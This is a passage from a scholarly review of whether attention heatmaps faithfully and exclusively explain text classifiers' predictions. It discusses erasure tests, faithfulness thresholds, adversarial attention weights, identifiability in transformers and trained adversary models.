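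Neely and colleagues had other reasons besides these low figures for rejecting agreement between methods as a test. Rankings can correlate poorly even when the heatmaps look alike. In one film review, nearly all the methods highlighted roughly the same words, but the average tau was 0.01. The test also assumes there is one ideal ranking that every good method should recover, and nobody has shown that such a ranking exists.

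Their figures for the LSTM give the 2019 test more support. On film reviews, the setting closest to Jain and Wallace's experiments, the five other methods correlated with one another at 0.44 to 0.97 and with attention at only 0.11 to 0.25. Four of the five use gradients, which might explain why they agree, but LIME does not use gradients and still correlated with those four at 0.44 to 0.65. So Wiegreffe and Pinter had reason to find the experiments convincing for the models they were discussing. The test loses this basis for transformers, and it is weaker for tasks with pairs of sentences, where the other methods agree less even on the LSTM.

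None of this shows that attention weights are faithful, though. If six rankings disagree with one another, at most one can be correct if they all measure the same thing. But they may measure different things. A gradient measures the effect of a tiny change to a word's input representation, while a leave-one-out score measures the effect of deleting the word, so both can be accurate and still disagree.

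Neely and colleagues recommend trying several methods and having people check which explanations match human intuition for the use at hand, instead of relying on agreement between methods. As a test of faithfulness, this breaks Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against human judgement. An explanation that matches intuition may be accurate, or it may miss something unintuitive that the model did. Neely and colleagues' plan for future work fits the rule better. They want to construct artificial data with a known correct ranking and see whether the methods recover it.

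### Degrees of faithfulness

Jacovi and Goldberg, who called a strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn", thought much of this literature followed an unproductive pattern in which researchers found a case where a method broke one of the assumptions and declared the method unfaithful. Jacovi and Goldberg expected every method to fail in this way eventually.

Jacovi and Goldberg argue that an explanation approximates the model's reasoning and therefore loses information. There are fewer possible explanations than possible reasoning processes, so on some inputs the explanation must differ from the reasoning. This shows that explanations are incomplete, not that they are inaccurate. "The classifier ignored the last sentence" leaves out nearly everything about the computation and can still be true. The argument applies more strongly to a heatmap, because it assigns a value to every word, and with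 that many values some are likely to be wrong. Researchers have also repeatedly found odd behaviour in explanations of large non-linear networks, which supports Jacovi and Goldberg's argument.

They propose to grade faithfulness instead. A method might be faithful enough for one model and task but not another, or faithful only on some kinds of input. Jain and Wallace's exception for hospital notes that indicate diabetes, where a few words are strong evidence, already suggests that faithfulness can depend on the input.

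If faithfulness is a matter of degree, anyone claiming that attention explains a model's output has to name the model, the task, the measure and the score that counts as high enough. That threshold is the hardest part to justify, and Jain and Wallace had already called it subjective for their correlations. Jacovi and Goldberg want researchers to be able to say when a method is "sufficiently faithful" to be useful in practice, and they leave the formal definition as a challenge to the field. They still treat usefulness as separate from faithfulness, but they use it to decide how faithful an explanation needs to be.

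A threshold for faithfulness could be low, such as doing better than randomly chosen words, or high, such as almost never misleading a doctor. Attention would often count as an explanation under the low threshold, but probably no one has shown that it meets the high one. Two people who accept every experimental result could therefore still disagree about whether attention explains a model's output.

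### Removing words

If other methods cannot serve as the standard, an explanation has to be tested against the model itself. The usual test is erasure, which removes part of the input and checks how the output changes. Serrano and Smith erased attention weights inside the network, while most later tests remove words from the text.

Two common measures of faithfulness are comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Comprehensiveness is how much the model's confidence in its original prediction falls when one removes the words that the explanation ranks highest. A large fall is good for the explanation. Sufficiency is how much that confidence falls when one keeps only those words, so a small fall is good. In the four-word review, removing the hidden state at "brilliant" lowers the probability of "favourable" from 0.92 to 0.38, and keeping only that state raises it to 0.98, so the explanation "brilliant"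 does well on both measures.

Both measures depend on how much the output changes and very little on the direction in which each word pushes it. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, argued that a faithful explanation must also get the direction right. Their test replaces the word or image region with the largest weight in the explanation. If that weight is positive, the model's confidence should fall. If confidence rises instead, the explanation has presented evidence against the prediction as a reason for it, which the test counts as a violation.

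They tested nine explanation methods on eight model architectures. The table shows failure rates on three datasets for raw attention weights and for variants that multiply each weight by its gradient or by one part of the gradient.

| Explanation | Yelp reviews | News topics | Questions about pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention weight alone | 0.31 | 0.28 | 0.40 |
| Weight times gradient | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.06 |
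| Weight times size of gradient, sign ignored | 0.15 | 0.07 | 0.25 |
| Weight times sign of gradient, size ignored | 0.16 | 0.18 | 0.27 |

Liu and colleagues attribute the poor results for raw attention to its weights never being negative, which means they cannot mark a word as counting against the prediction. That cannot be the whole reason, because multiplying the weights by the size of the gradient leaves them all positive and still reduces violations by between a third and three quarters. Raw attention must therefore also give the wrong word the highest weight. The size of the gradient probably helps because a word with a large effect usually supports the class that the model chose.

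The test depends on reading a dark word in a heatmap as "this supported the prediction". A violation is not a problem for someone who reads it as "this affected the prediction, one way or the other". The result is most damaging to the ordinary reading, that the classifier called the review favourable because of the shaded word.

Explanations that failed this test could still do well on others. On two models that answer questions about pictures, raw attention got the direction of a word's influence wrong in about 40 per cent of cases, yet its sufficiency scores were comparable to those of attention multiplied by the gradient, and sometimes better. This is probably because the older measures remove many words at once, which hides an error about the top-ranked word.

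### The choice of how to remove them

In any erasure test, the model's confidence may fall because a text with words missing is unlike anything in its training data, whether or not the missing words mattered. Liu and colleagues dealt with this by removing words in three ways and averaging the results. They cut the word out, set its attention weight to zero, or replaced it with a neutral marker. Averaging is reasonable if the three ways give roughly similar results.

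Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *ICE*, measured how much faithfulness results depend on the way words are removed. They tested seven language models with between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters on four English datasets, with 500 examples from each. For every example, they kept the 20 per cent of tokens that an explanation ranked highest and removed the rest by one of two methods. Deletion cuts them out. Retrieval infill keeps the text the same length by replacing them with tokens from other examples, excluding any that would give away the answer.

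They then repeated the procedure with 50 random sets of the same number of tokens. The explanation's win rate is the percentage of random sets that it beats at preserving the model's original prediction, so chance would give 50 per cent. This comparison matters because removing almost anything harms the output. In a separate experiment on the written reasoning steps of larger models, Basu and Chakraborty compared their verdicts with those of ERASER, an established benchmark that uses raw comprehensiveness scores. The verdicts differed in 53 of 120 cases, and in 49 of those ERASER's was the positive one, often where random steps would have scored about as well.

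Some of their win rates on the language models follow. In the e-SNLI dataset, the model must decide whether the first sentence of a pair implies the second, contradicts it or does neither.

| Model, dataset and explanation | Deletion | Retrieval infill |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, attention | 86.4% | 42.6% |
| Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, gradients | 83.7% | 83.4% |
| Qwen 2.5 on e-SNLI, attention | 77.3% | 77.5% |
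| Llama-3.2 on film reviews (IMDb), attention | 71.3% | 91.8% |

With deletion, attention looks like an excellent explanation of Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI and is slightly ahead of gradients. With retrieval infill, it does worse than random tokens and is 41 points behind gradients, although the model, sentences and attention weights are the same in both tests. On long film reviews, the difference is reversed for most models, perhaps because deleting 80 per cent of a long review leaves little readable text.

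This is the largest gap Basu and Chakraborty found. They treat a win rate above 55 per cent as positive evidence, and switching between the two methods moved attention across that line in only 5 of 28 comparisons. Still, someone who uses only one method can't assume that the other would give the same verdict. Results also depend on the wording of the prompt. When GPT-2 classified the sentiment of short reviews, attention's win rate ranged from 43 to 73 per cent across five prompts.

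Basu and Chakraborty conclude that faithfulness depends on the method of removal and is not a fixed property of an explanation. On Jacovi and Goldberg's definition, this is not quite right. Llama-3.2 computed its answer to the original sentences in one particular way, and changing those sentences afterwards affects only the measurement, not how accurately the heatmap describes that computation. The two methods arguably measure different things, since one compares a text containing the unshaded words with a text that lacks them, and the other compares it with a text that has unrelated words in their place. The same words may matter in one comparison and hardly at all in the other. Basu and Chakraborty recommend reporting at least two methods of removal and treating a gap between them as uncertainty about the explanation, which is sound advice on either view.

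Their results also bear on the 2019 correlation test. With deletion, 18 of the 56 combinations of model, dataset and explanation did worse than random tokens. Of those 18, 14 used gradient explanations and four used attention. For these models, at least by this measure, agreement with gradients would be weak evidence that an explanation is faithful. The study averages attention over all layers and heads, which may matter here because individual heads could do better or worse.

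Basu and Chakraborty also compared the tokens that explanations picked out on e-SNLI with the words people had marked as the reasons for the answer. For all three models they checked, the overlap had almost no correlation with the win rate (below 0.04 in absolute value). This supports Jacovi and Goldberg's rule against using human judgement to assess faithfulness, but Basu and Chakraborty do not fully follow that rule. To validate their approach, they use four examples in which gradients favour words like "a" over words like "gorgeous", and they treat these explanations as known to be unfaithful. The win rates were 0 per cent under both methods of removal, as they expected. But their assumption that "gorgeous" must have mattered more to the model rests on a human expectation about how to classify reviews.

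Their cut-offs show how hard it is to decide how much faithfulness is enough. On their scale, a win rate of 55 to 60 per cent is weakly faithful and anything above 60 is faithful, but their worked example labels 68 per cent "weakly faithful". Random tokens provide a natural zero point at 50 per cent, but there is no comparable reference point for when an explanation becomes good enough.

### Tests that could refute an explanation

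Šekrst and Geld (2026) argued in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that a check on an explanation has to be able to refute it. They criticize a technique that translates a language model's internal state into an English description, rebuilds the state from that description, and scores the description by how close the rebuilt state is to the original. They object that a description can pick out the right state but be wrong about what the state does. Suppose a description says that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to rebuild the state, so the score provides no evidence for the second.

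They contrast this with a 2025 experiment by Lindsey and colleagues. A model had to name the capital of the state that contains Dallas, and the proposed explanation was that it first represented "Texas" internally and then moved to "Austin". The researchers suppressed the internal feature for Texas and inserted the one for California, and the model answered "Sacramento". If the explanation had been wrong, the answer would probably not have changed in that way.

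Šekrst and Geld do not discuss attention heatmaps, but their condition separates the tests of attention fairly well. A low correlation with gradients does not refute a heatmap, because attention may be wrong, gradients may be wrong, or both may be right about different things. A removal test can refute a heatmap if someone first states what the shading means, for example that the shaded words mattered more than random words would have, or that a particular word supported the prediction. Even then, an apparent refutation may result from the method of removal. For Llama-3.2 on e-SNLI, deletion supports the first claim and retrieval infill counts against it, so neither result alone shows whether the claim is true.

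Šekrst and Geld treat faithfulness as a matter of degree and propose scoring an explanation by the share of its predictions about altered cases that turn out to be correct. They also outline how to set a threshold, which should be higher when the consequences of acting on a wrong explanation are more serious. For exploratory work, they think a known error rate may be enough. In an audit of a model suspected of deception, they want an explanation to pass an intervention test before it enters the record.

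## Exclusivity: whether an explanation must be the only one

An explanation can be accurate without being the only accurate one. Jain and Wallace nevertheless argued for rejecting attention heatmaps because very different weights could produce the same output, and they designed a search to find such weights.

### The search for alternative weights

The search starts from a trained classifier and one text. It keeps the hidden states and the output layer fixed and changes only the attention weights, looking for weights as different as possible from the model's own that barely change the output. Jain and Wallace call the results adversarial attention weights. Let $\hat{\alpha}$ be the model's own weights, and let $\hat{y}(\alpha)$ be the output when the weights $\alpha$ take their place. The search looks for $k$ sets of weights that

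$$\text{maximise} \quad \sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \hat{\alpha}) + \frac{1}{k(k-1)} \sum_{i<j} \mathrm{JSD}(\alpha^{(i)}, \alpha^{(j)})$$

$$\text{subject to} \quad \mathrm{TVD}\big(\hat{y}(\alpha^{(i)}), \hat{y}(\hat{\alpha})\big) \le \epsilon \ \text{ for every } i.$$

The sum over $i$ rewards distance from the model's own weights, and the sum over pairs rewards alternatives that also differ from one another. The tolerance $\epsilon$ is 0.01 for text classification and 0.05 for question answering, where there are more possible answers and many tiny changes can add up to a large TVD. In practice, Jain and Wallace replace the strict limit with a heavy penalty for exceeding it. For each text, they record the largest JSD among the alternatives that stayed within the tolerance.

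For many texts this figure was close to 0.69, the highest value JSD can take. Heatmaps with a single very dark word were only slightly harder to replace. Every dataset contained many texts in which one word had a high weight but a very different heatmap still gave the same output.

The review in which the dark word moves from "waste" to "was" is one such case, and it shows how loose the tolerance can be. The classifier gave the review a 0.01 probability of being favourable, so a tolerance of 0.01 allows anything from 0 to 0.02. The classifier computes this probability from a score $z$, which was originally about −4.6, and any score below about −3.9 passes. The same tolerance limits the score much more tightly when the probability is near 0.5, so the search has most freedom when the classifier is most confident.

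The main exception was again the task of recognising diabetes, where a few words are strong evidence. When the classifier had found diabetes, the search usually could not move the weights far without changing the output, but it could when the classifier had not found diabetes.

### From the experiment to the conclusion

The reasoning that leads from these results to the title of the paper has five steps:

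1. Suppose that the model's own heatmap shows which words were responsible for the output.
2. A very different heatmap goes with the same output.
3. This alternative heatmap is as good an explanation as the model's own.
4. The two heatmaps cannot both be right.
5. So the model's own heatmap does not explain the output.

The conclusion is slightly too strong, even if the premises are true. If two rival explanations are equally good and at most one is right, nobody has a reason to prefer the model's own heatmap, but it could still be right. Jain and Wallace are more careful near the end of their paper, where they write that one cannot conclude that the model made its prediction because it attended to the text in a particular way. To conclude that attention "does not explain" the prediction, they need a further principle, that an account counts as an explanation only if something favours it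 over its rivals. That principle seems reasonable. Most of the dispute has been about whether the alternative heatmap is as good as the original, and whether the two are rivals at all.

### Why alternatives are easy to find

Suppose a classifier reads the three-word review "superb gentle comedy". Each hidden state has an output score, $\theta^\top h_t$, which is what $z$ would be if that state had all the weight. The scores are 4 for "superb", 1 for "gentle" and 2 for "comedy". The table shows two sets of weights.

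| Word | Output score | Model's own weights | Alternative weights | Range of weights that can give 2.6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| superb | 4 | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.30 to 0.53 |
| gentle | 1 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 to 0.47 |
| comedy | 2 | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0 to 0.70 |

The model's own weights give 4 × 0.5 + 1 × 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 2.6, and the alternative weights give 4 × 0.3 + 2 × 0.7 = 2.6, so the probability that the review is favourable is 0.93 in both cases. Yet "comedy" is the faintest word in the model's own heatmap and the darkest in the alternative. Any mixture of the two sets of weights also gives 2.6. Half of each, for example, is (0.4, 0.2, 0.4), which gives 1.6 + 0.2 + 0.8 = 2.6.

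The same thing happens in longer texts. A text of $T$ words has $T$ weights, which must sum to one and reproduce the model's original output. These two equations leave $T - 2$ weights free to vary. Softmax weights are always above zero, so small enough changes keep them all positive. For an average IMDb review of 179 tokens, the weights that give exactly the same output form a family with 177 dimensions. (If every output score were the same, there would be 178, since any weights would do.) Wiegreffe and Pinter made the same point informally when they said that Jain and Wallace's result was no surprise.

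If exclusivity means that no other weights would give the same output, no classifier that averages the hidden states of a long text into one number can satisfy it, so failing that test reveals nothing about a particular classifier. Jain and Wallace's finding was more specific because they asked how far the alternatives were from the original weights, which the number of dimensions does not determine.

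If one word in a 500-word hospital note has an output score of 6 and every other word has −1, an output of 2.5 requires a weight of exactly 0.5 on the important word, because 6 × 0.5 − 1 × 0.5 = 2.5. The other 499 words can share the remaining 0.5 in any way, so the family of heatmaps that produce this output still has 498 dimensions. But they all give the important word the same weight, so the JSD between any two of them is at most 0.35. This is probably close to what happened with the diabetes notes, which average 1,858 tokens and are among the longest texts in the study.

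The opposite case is a text in which nearly every word could produce the output by itself. Tutek and Šnajder (2020), in *Staying True to Your Word*, found that this was common in LSTM classifiers like those of the 2019 papers. For each hidden state, they calculated the probability that the classifier would give the same prediction if all the attention weight were on that state, then averaged these probabilities over the words of each text. The average was 0.89 for news articles, 0.81 for posts about baseball or hockey and 0.71 for sentences from film reviews, where 0.5 is neutral. Even neutral words scored nearly the same as the whole text, probably because the LSTM had passed information to them from more informative words nearby.

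In such a text, the search can put all the weight on an arbitrary word. If the original weights were spread evenly over 179 tokens, this would give a JSD of about 0.68, almost the maximum. The search is also biased toward such extreme weights. For a classifier with one output number, the maximum JSD from the original weights can always be reached by putting weight on at most two words. Wiegreffe and Pinter show a review praising "brilliant and moving performances" in which Jain and Wallace's search gave all the weight to one arbitrary token, while the score stayed above 0.998.

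JSD also doesn't depend on which words the weight moves between. In one of Jain and Wallace's examples, a two-sentence text says that John and Sandra both travelled to the garden, and the question is "Where is Sandra?". Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that in the question-answering examples the search picks another occurrence of the correct word. A heatmap that shades the other "garden" is very different by JSD, but a reader might not consider it a different explanation.

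### Weights that the model never computed

Wiegreffe and Pinter's objection to weights inserted by hand applies to the third step. The alternative heatmap is a worse explanation than the original because the model did not compute it.

Jain and Wallace regard the last part of the network as a function that takes hidden states and attention weights and returns an output. They define how likely a set of weights is to generate a given output by how close the function's result comes to that output. By this definition, two sets of weights that give the same output are equally likely, which is why Jain and Wallace treat them as equal. But the definition leaves out the attention layer, which determines which weights occur.

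For example, many combinations of dishes add up to a £26 restaurant bill, so the total alone does not show which one a table ordered. The itemised bill still explains the total better than an invented list with the same sum, because it lists what the table ordered.

Chajewska and Halpern (1997) formalize this idea in *Defining Explanation in Probabilistic Systems*. They were designing systems that explain their conclusions to a user, and they expected that there would usually be several competing explanations. They rate each explanation on its explanatory power, which is the factor by which it raises the probability of the fact to be explained, and its prior, which is how probable the explanation was before anyone observed that fact. One explanation is at least as good as another only if it rates at least as high on both.

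In Chajewska and Halpern's example, a bag holds 99 coins that land heads nine times in ten and one coin that lands tails nine times in ten. Someone tosses a coin drawn from the bag and gets tails. One explanation is that it was the odd coin. This explains the result well, with an explanatory power of about 8.3, but its prior is only 0.01. The other explanation is that it was an ordinary coin. This has a prior of 0.99 but an explanatory power of about 0.9, which means that tails is slightly less likely with an ordinary coin than it was before the type of coin was known. Chajewska and Halpern call the two explanations incomparable and leave the choice to the user.

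By analogy, two sets of attention weights that give the same output have the same explanatory power, but the adversarial weights have a much lower prior because a trained attention layer would rarely produce them. They are then the worse explanation, and Jain and Wallace, who claim that the two are equally good, consider only explanatory power. The analogy is imperfect because Chajewska and Halpern's user does not know which explanation is true, whereas anyone can read off the weights that the model used. Probability matters more to someone who has only the outputs and wonders what kind of model produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter address that situation by training models to imitate the original with different attention weights, and by retraining the original from different random starting points.

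Jain and Wallace's defenders can still repeat the earlier reply that even weights the model would never produce can test whether changing the attention changes the output. This is a good reply, but it uses the adversarial weights only as a case in which the attention differed and the output stayed the same, so they no longer need to be a rival explanation.

### Whether both heatmaps can be right

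Wiegreffe and Pinter also deny that the alternatives are a problem, since attention offers one explanation among several. This reply works only if the explanations are compatible. Two explanations are rivals if they cannot both be true. "The lamp went out because the bulb failed" and "the lamp went out because of a power cut" are usually rivals. When two people push a car together, an explanation that names one person is compatible with an explanation that names the other, and each is part of a fuller explanation.

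Whether two heatmaps are competing explanations depends on how people interpret them, and they do so in several ways. The table applies three interpretations to the two sets of weights for "superb gentle comedy".

| What a heatmap claims | Is the alternative as good as the original? | Are the two rivals? |
|---|---|---|
| The model gave these words these weights | No, because only the original is true | Yes |
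| These words were enough to support the output | Yes | No, because both can be true |
| The output would have been different with other weights | Yes, because both are false | Not in the usual sense, because each refutes the other |

Jain and Wallace's argument depends on the two heatmaps being equally good and in conflict. If a heatmap is a record of the computation, the two conflict but are not equally good. If it shows which words could support the output, they are equally good but do not conflict. The argument succeeds only if a heatmap is a claim about what would have happened with other weights. In that case, the argument refutes the heatmap directly, and whether an explanation must be the only one hardly matters.

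Many people who publish heatmaps probably do intend something like this last claim, so the argument matters. But in its strict form, where any other weights would have changed the output, the claim cannot be true of an averaging classifier. A weaker version can be true. According to the table of weights above, no distribution that gives "superb" less than 0.3 can produce 2.6, however it divides the rest. So the output would have been lower if "superb" had received very little weight, but not necessarily if "gentle" had received none.

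Philosophers of science have a further reason to expect several correct explanations. *Why Attention is Not Explanation* (Grimsley, Mayfield and Bursten, 2020) summarises Bas van Fraassen's pragmatic theory, in which an explanation answers a why-question that always has a contrast class, the set of alternatives the asker has in mind. The same event can raise different questions. "Why did she take the train?" may mean "why not the bus?" or "why did she travel at all?", and a good answer to one may be useless for the other.

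All three output scores in "superb gentle comedy" are positive, so $z$ lies between 1 and 4 whatever the weights are, and the probability of "favourable" lies between 0.73 and 0.98. The classifier would therefore have called the review favourable with any weights, so the weights do not explain that verdict. They do help to explain why the probability was 0.93 and not 0.75, which would have required nearly all the weight to be on "gentle". The hidden states and the output layer explain the verdict, while explaining the degree of confidence also requires the weights, and the two explanations are compatible. By setting a tolerance of 0.01, Jain and Wallace in effect asked about the exact probability, although most readers of a heatmap probably want to know about the verdict.

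Grimsley and colleagues describe Jain and Wallace's result as a loss of uniqueness, and add that an unintuitive explanation is not necessarily wrong. They suggest that if very different weights give the same output, there may be a second, unnoticed causal route from the input to the prediction. The "was" heatmap could be an example. If nearly all the weight is on "was" and the classifier still returns about 0.01, the hidden state at "was" must be strong evidence for an unfavourable verdict. It may contain information about "waste" or other complaints in the review. The heatmap would then tell a reader something true about the hidden state, but would mislead anyone who took it to be about the word "was", a risk the original heatmap also carries.

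### Showing every explanation

If there are several good explanations, Jain and Wallace would like the model to highlight all of them. Chajewska and Halpern would also want more than one shown in some cases. If a sheltered patch of lawn is wet, rain is a fairly probable explanation, while rain with strong wind is less probable but explains the wet patch better. They think a useful system should present both and let the user decide.

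Two explanations are easy to present, but a family of weights with 177 dimensions contains infinitely many heatmaps. Most of them differ in ways that nobody cares about, since, as Tutek and Šnajder note, one can produce endless alternatives by moving weight around among the same few words. A more practical way to meet Jain and Wallace's demand would be to show the lowest and highest weight for each word that are compatible with the output. For "superb gentle comedy", this would show that "superb" always has a weight of at least 0.3 and that the other two words can each drop to zero. For the invented hospital note, it would show that the important word has a weight of exactly 0.5. Jain and Wallace themselves suggest a cruder measure, how far the weights for a given text can move before the output changes by more than the tolerance.

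Another option is to build models with fewer alternative explanations. Tutek and Šnajder did this by penalising an LSTM during training when its hidden states moved too far from the vectors of the words at the same positions. The average score of single words moved towards neutral, from 0.89 to 0.62 on the news articles and from 0.71 to 0.59 on the film sentences, while classification was nearly as good as before. On full-length film reviews, replacing the learned weights with equal ones after training lowered F1 (a measure of classification accuracy, out of 100) by 10 points for the ordinary model and 56 for the penalised one. Tutek and Šnajder regard the larger drop as a good sign because it suggests that fewer explanations are open to the model. They left the diabetes notes out of this comparison because every change to the weights there reduced F1 to zero, which fits Jain and Wallace's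 exception.

The method makes attention a better explanation of the new model, not of the old one. Tutek and Šnajder also warn that the method is not foolproof and that a single bad explanation could have consequences where people act on it. Their definition of a good explanation is open to question, because it relies on a person to say which words are relevant to the decision, and the classifier may have used other words.

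Jain and Wallace's preferred remedy suggests that even they do not need exclusivity. They recommend models that select a small part of the text and base the prediction on that part alone, and they say that the selected words are then responsible for the output "by construction". But a different selection could give the same prediction. For example, a review with two damning sentences would get the same prediction whichever one the model read. If the selected words are still responsible for the output, an explanation can be good without being the only one.

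### Identifiability in transformers

Each attention head in a transformer has the same problem. Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, discuss it in terms of identifiability. Attention weights are identifiable if no other weights could have produced the same output. A head's output is a weighted average of vectors with $d_v$ entries, and Brunner and colleagues (2020) proved that if the text has more than $d_v$ tokens, infinitely many sets of numbers give the same average. Naim and Asher build on this proof by requiring the numbers to sum to one, which raises the threshold to $d_v + 1$ tokens. This agrees with the earlier count for a single output number, where $d_v = 1$ and alternatives appear as soon as there are more than two words. In the standard BERT model, each head's vectors have 64 entries, so the weights are not identifiable for any text longer than 65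 tokens.

Exclusivity matters to Naim and Asher because they think a faithful explanation must imply that the output would have been different without the feature it cites. If infinitely many sets of attention weights lead to the same output, they argue, we can no longer say that different weights would have changed the prediction.

That goes too far if it covers every statement of this kind. If some different weights give the same output, that shows only that not every difference matters. "Had the weights been different" is as vague as "had she left at a different time", because what follows depends on which difference is meant. In the three-word review, moving weight from "superb" to "gentle" always lowers the output, and only changes in one exact proportion leave it the same. Naim and Asher partly allow for this. They say that counterfactuals need a measure of how similar two cases are,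 and that tiny numerical differences in the weights should not count. They also accept that several sufficient clues in a film review may be harmless, but they are bothered by a large and varied set of weights with nothing obvious in common, which leaves people asking why all of these weights produce the output.

Their solution, which they call efficient attention, removes from each set of weights the part that has no effect on the head's output. Any two sets of weights that give the same output reduce to the same efficient weights, which leaves only one explanation. For "superb gentle comedy", the model's own weights (0.5, 0.4, 0.1) and the alternative (0.3, 0, 0.7) both become about (0.43, 0.26, 0.31), which again gives an output of 2.6.

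This restores uniqueness by choosing one representative, the efficient weights, which are the most even weights that sum to one and give the same output. There is no reason to expect the model's own weights to be even. They were 0.4 for "gentle" and 0.1 for "comedy", whereas the efficient weight for "comedy" is higher than the one for "gentle". Naim and Asher argue that a model with efficient weights is not just an approximation of the original, since each layer passes on the same result. That is true, but it is also true of a model with the alternative weights. A reader who objected to the adversarial heatmap because the model never computed it should object to the efficient weights for the same reason.

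Naim and Asher present their method as an improvement on an earlier one by Brunner and colleagues, whose reduced weights can be negative, which makes them hard to read as shares of attention. Their proof that efficient weights are never negative cannot be right. For example, if three words have output scores of 0, 1 and 2 and weights of 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01, the efficient weights are about 0.82, 0.33 and −0.15. These sum to one and give the correct output, but a heatmap cannot sensibly shade a word by −0.15.

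The method also seems to miss Jain and Wallace's alternatives, which started the dispute. Naim and Asher tested it on the 2019 datasets and the LSTM classifier of Wiegreffe and Pinter, whose hidden states have 256 entries if the settings were the same. Alternatives that preserve the averaged vector are certain to exist only for texts longer than 257 tokens, and the average text length in the four datasets ranges from 19 to 179. For most of these texts, the averaged vector probably determines the weights, so the method has little to remove. Jain and Wallace's alternatives can change that vector as long as the output layer still turns it into nearly the same probability.

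Naim and Asher's own results are consistent with this. They compared the efficient weights of the original classifier with those of a second model trained to imitate it using different attention. They call the differences negligible by one measure of distance. By a second measure, which is 0 for identical weights and cannot exceed 1, the average distance was 0.33 on film reviews, although the two models' predictions were almost perfectly correlated. It was 0.70 on the baseball and hockey posts, but the second model imitated the first poorly there, so different weights are less surprising. Naim and Asher consider the second measure less reliable because it is sensitive to dataset size. But if efficient weights were unique for each prediction, as they claim, the distance on film reviews should have been close to zero.

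## Exclusivity across models that behave alike

Jain and Wallace looked for alternative attention weights one text at a time, whereas Wiegreffe and Pinter accept only a complete trained model as an alternative. That model must make nearly the same predictions as the original on every text while using different attention weights.

### Variation between training runs

Attention weights also differ between models that were not deliberately trained to differ. A number called the seed determines the random parameters a network starts training from, and a new seed usually leads to a different trained network. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained their LSTM classifier from eight seeds and compared the attention weights with those of the original model to see how much variation was normal.

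On single sentences from film reviews, the attention weights changed little with the random seed. On hospital notes that did not indicate diabetes, they varied so much that Wiegreffe and Pinter describe them as relatively arbitrary. Wiegreffe and Pinter are therefore less impressed that Jain and Wallace's search could change the weights so much on those notes.

A critic could reply that exclusivity then fails on those notes even without an adversary. This is probably because a few words in a note can indicate diabetes, while the sign of its absence is that none of about 1,900 tokens mentions it. No token contains the reason for the prediction, so the weights can fall almost anywhere, and any heatmap of such a note will mislead someone who takes the dark words to be the reason.

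### The trained adversary

To find out how far a whole model's attention could move, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second model, the adversary $a$, to imitate the original model $b$. For each text, training tries to reduce

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathrm{TVD}(\hat{y}_a, \hat{y}_b) - \lambda \, \mathrm{KL}[\alpha_a \,\|\, \alpha_b].$$

The adversary does better when its output is closer to the original's and its attention is further from the original's. It is trained without the correct labels. $\lambda$ sets how much a change in attention counts relative to a change in output. JSD is calculated from KL, but KL has no upper limit. Suppose the adversary gives half its attention to a token that had a weight of 0.001 in the original. That token adds 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.001), or about 3.1, to the KL term. With $\lambda$ = 0.001, this helps the adversary as much as bringing its output 0.003 closer to the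 original's in TVD.

For each dataset, the table shows the adversary with the highest F1 among those with an average JSD above 0.4 from the original. F1 runs from 0 to 1. The "plain copy" is a model trained only to match the outputs ($\lambda$ = 0).

| Dataset | F1, original | F1, adversary | TVD, plain copy | TVD, adversary | JSD, adversary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes in hospital notes | 0.775 | 0.775 | 0.012 | 0.015 | 0.409 |
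| Chronic or acute anemia | 0.938 | 0.942 | 0.008 | 0.017 | 0.481 |
| Sentences from film reviews | 0.831 | 0.823 | 0.032 | 0.036 | 0.514 |
| Full film reviews (IMDb) | 0.902 | 0.906 | 0.011 | 0.014 | 0.405 |

The adversaries classify about as well as the originals. Even a plain copy's output differs from the original's, so the divergence added by the different attention is the gap between the two TVD columns, which is 0.009 for anemia and 0.003 or 0.004 elsewhere.

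As an adversary's attention moves further from the original model's, its predictions also differ more and its F1 falls. On full film reviews, an adversary with a JSD of 0.615 had a TVD of 0.022 and an F1 of 0.905. At a JSD of 0.691, where the adversary's attention hardly overlapped with the original's, the TVD was 0.038 and F1 was 0.888. F1 fell further on Diabetes, to 0.690 at a JSD of 0.646.

In their conference talk, Wiegreffe and Pinter explain how to read such figures. If the output starts to change as soon as the attention does, the weights are hard to manipulate, which supports using them as faithful explanations. If the output changes slowly, the weights are easy to manipulate. Most of the datasets showed slow change, and Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that this supports Jain and Wallace. But the search on single texts had achieved large differences in attention with much less change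 in output, so they call its result a considerable exaggeration. The weights were most clearly hard to manipulate for notes that do indicate diabetes, the same exception Jain and Wallace had found.

Tutek and Šnajder repeated the experiment with JSD in place of KL and found it hard to draw conclusions from the results. Their first objection is that an adversary trained on the original's outputs learns to make the same mistakes, so it probably uses similar patterns and attends to similar words. The plain copies are consistent with this, since their attention had an average JSD of only 0.04 to 0.10 from the original's although nothing in their training rewarded similar attention. If the objection is right, models trained on the correct labels instead might differ more in attention while being just as accurate, and the experiment understates the number of rivals.

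Their second objection is that a high JSD could mean the adversary has found either another good explanation or a bad one. Still, they found that an LSTM trained to retain more information about each word was harder to imitate with different attention, apart from one outlying result on the diabetes dataset. The exclusivity of the attention weights therefore depends partly on the model's training.

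### What a rival model is evidence of

The adversary's heatmap counts against the original's only if models with the same outputs reason in the same way, an assumption that Jacovi and Goldberg identified behind this experiment. The adversary is therefore weak evidence against attention as a faithful explanation of one particular model, and no evidence about plausibility, since nobody showed the heatmaps to readers. It is much stronger evidence against using heatmaps to identify important traits of a dataset. Some researchers had done this on the reasoning that a good classifier attends to the words that matter for the task, but the adversaries classify well while attending to different words.

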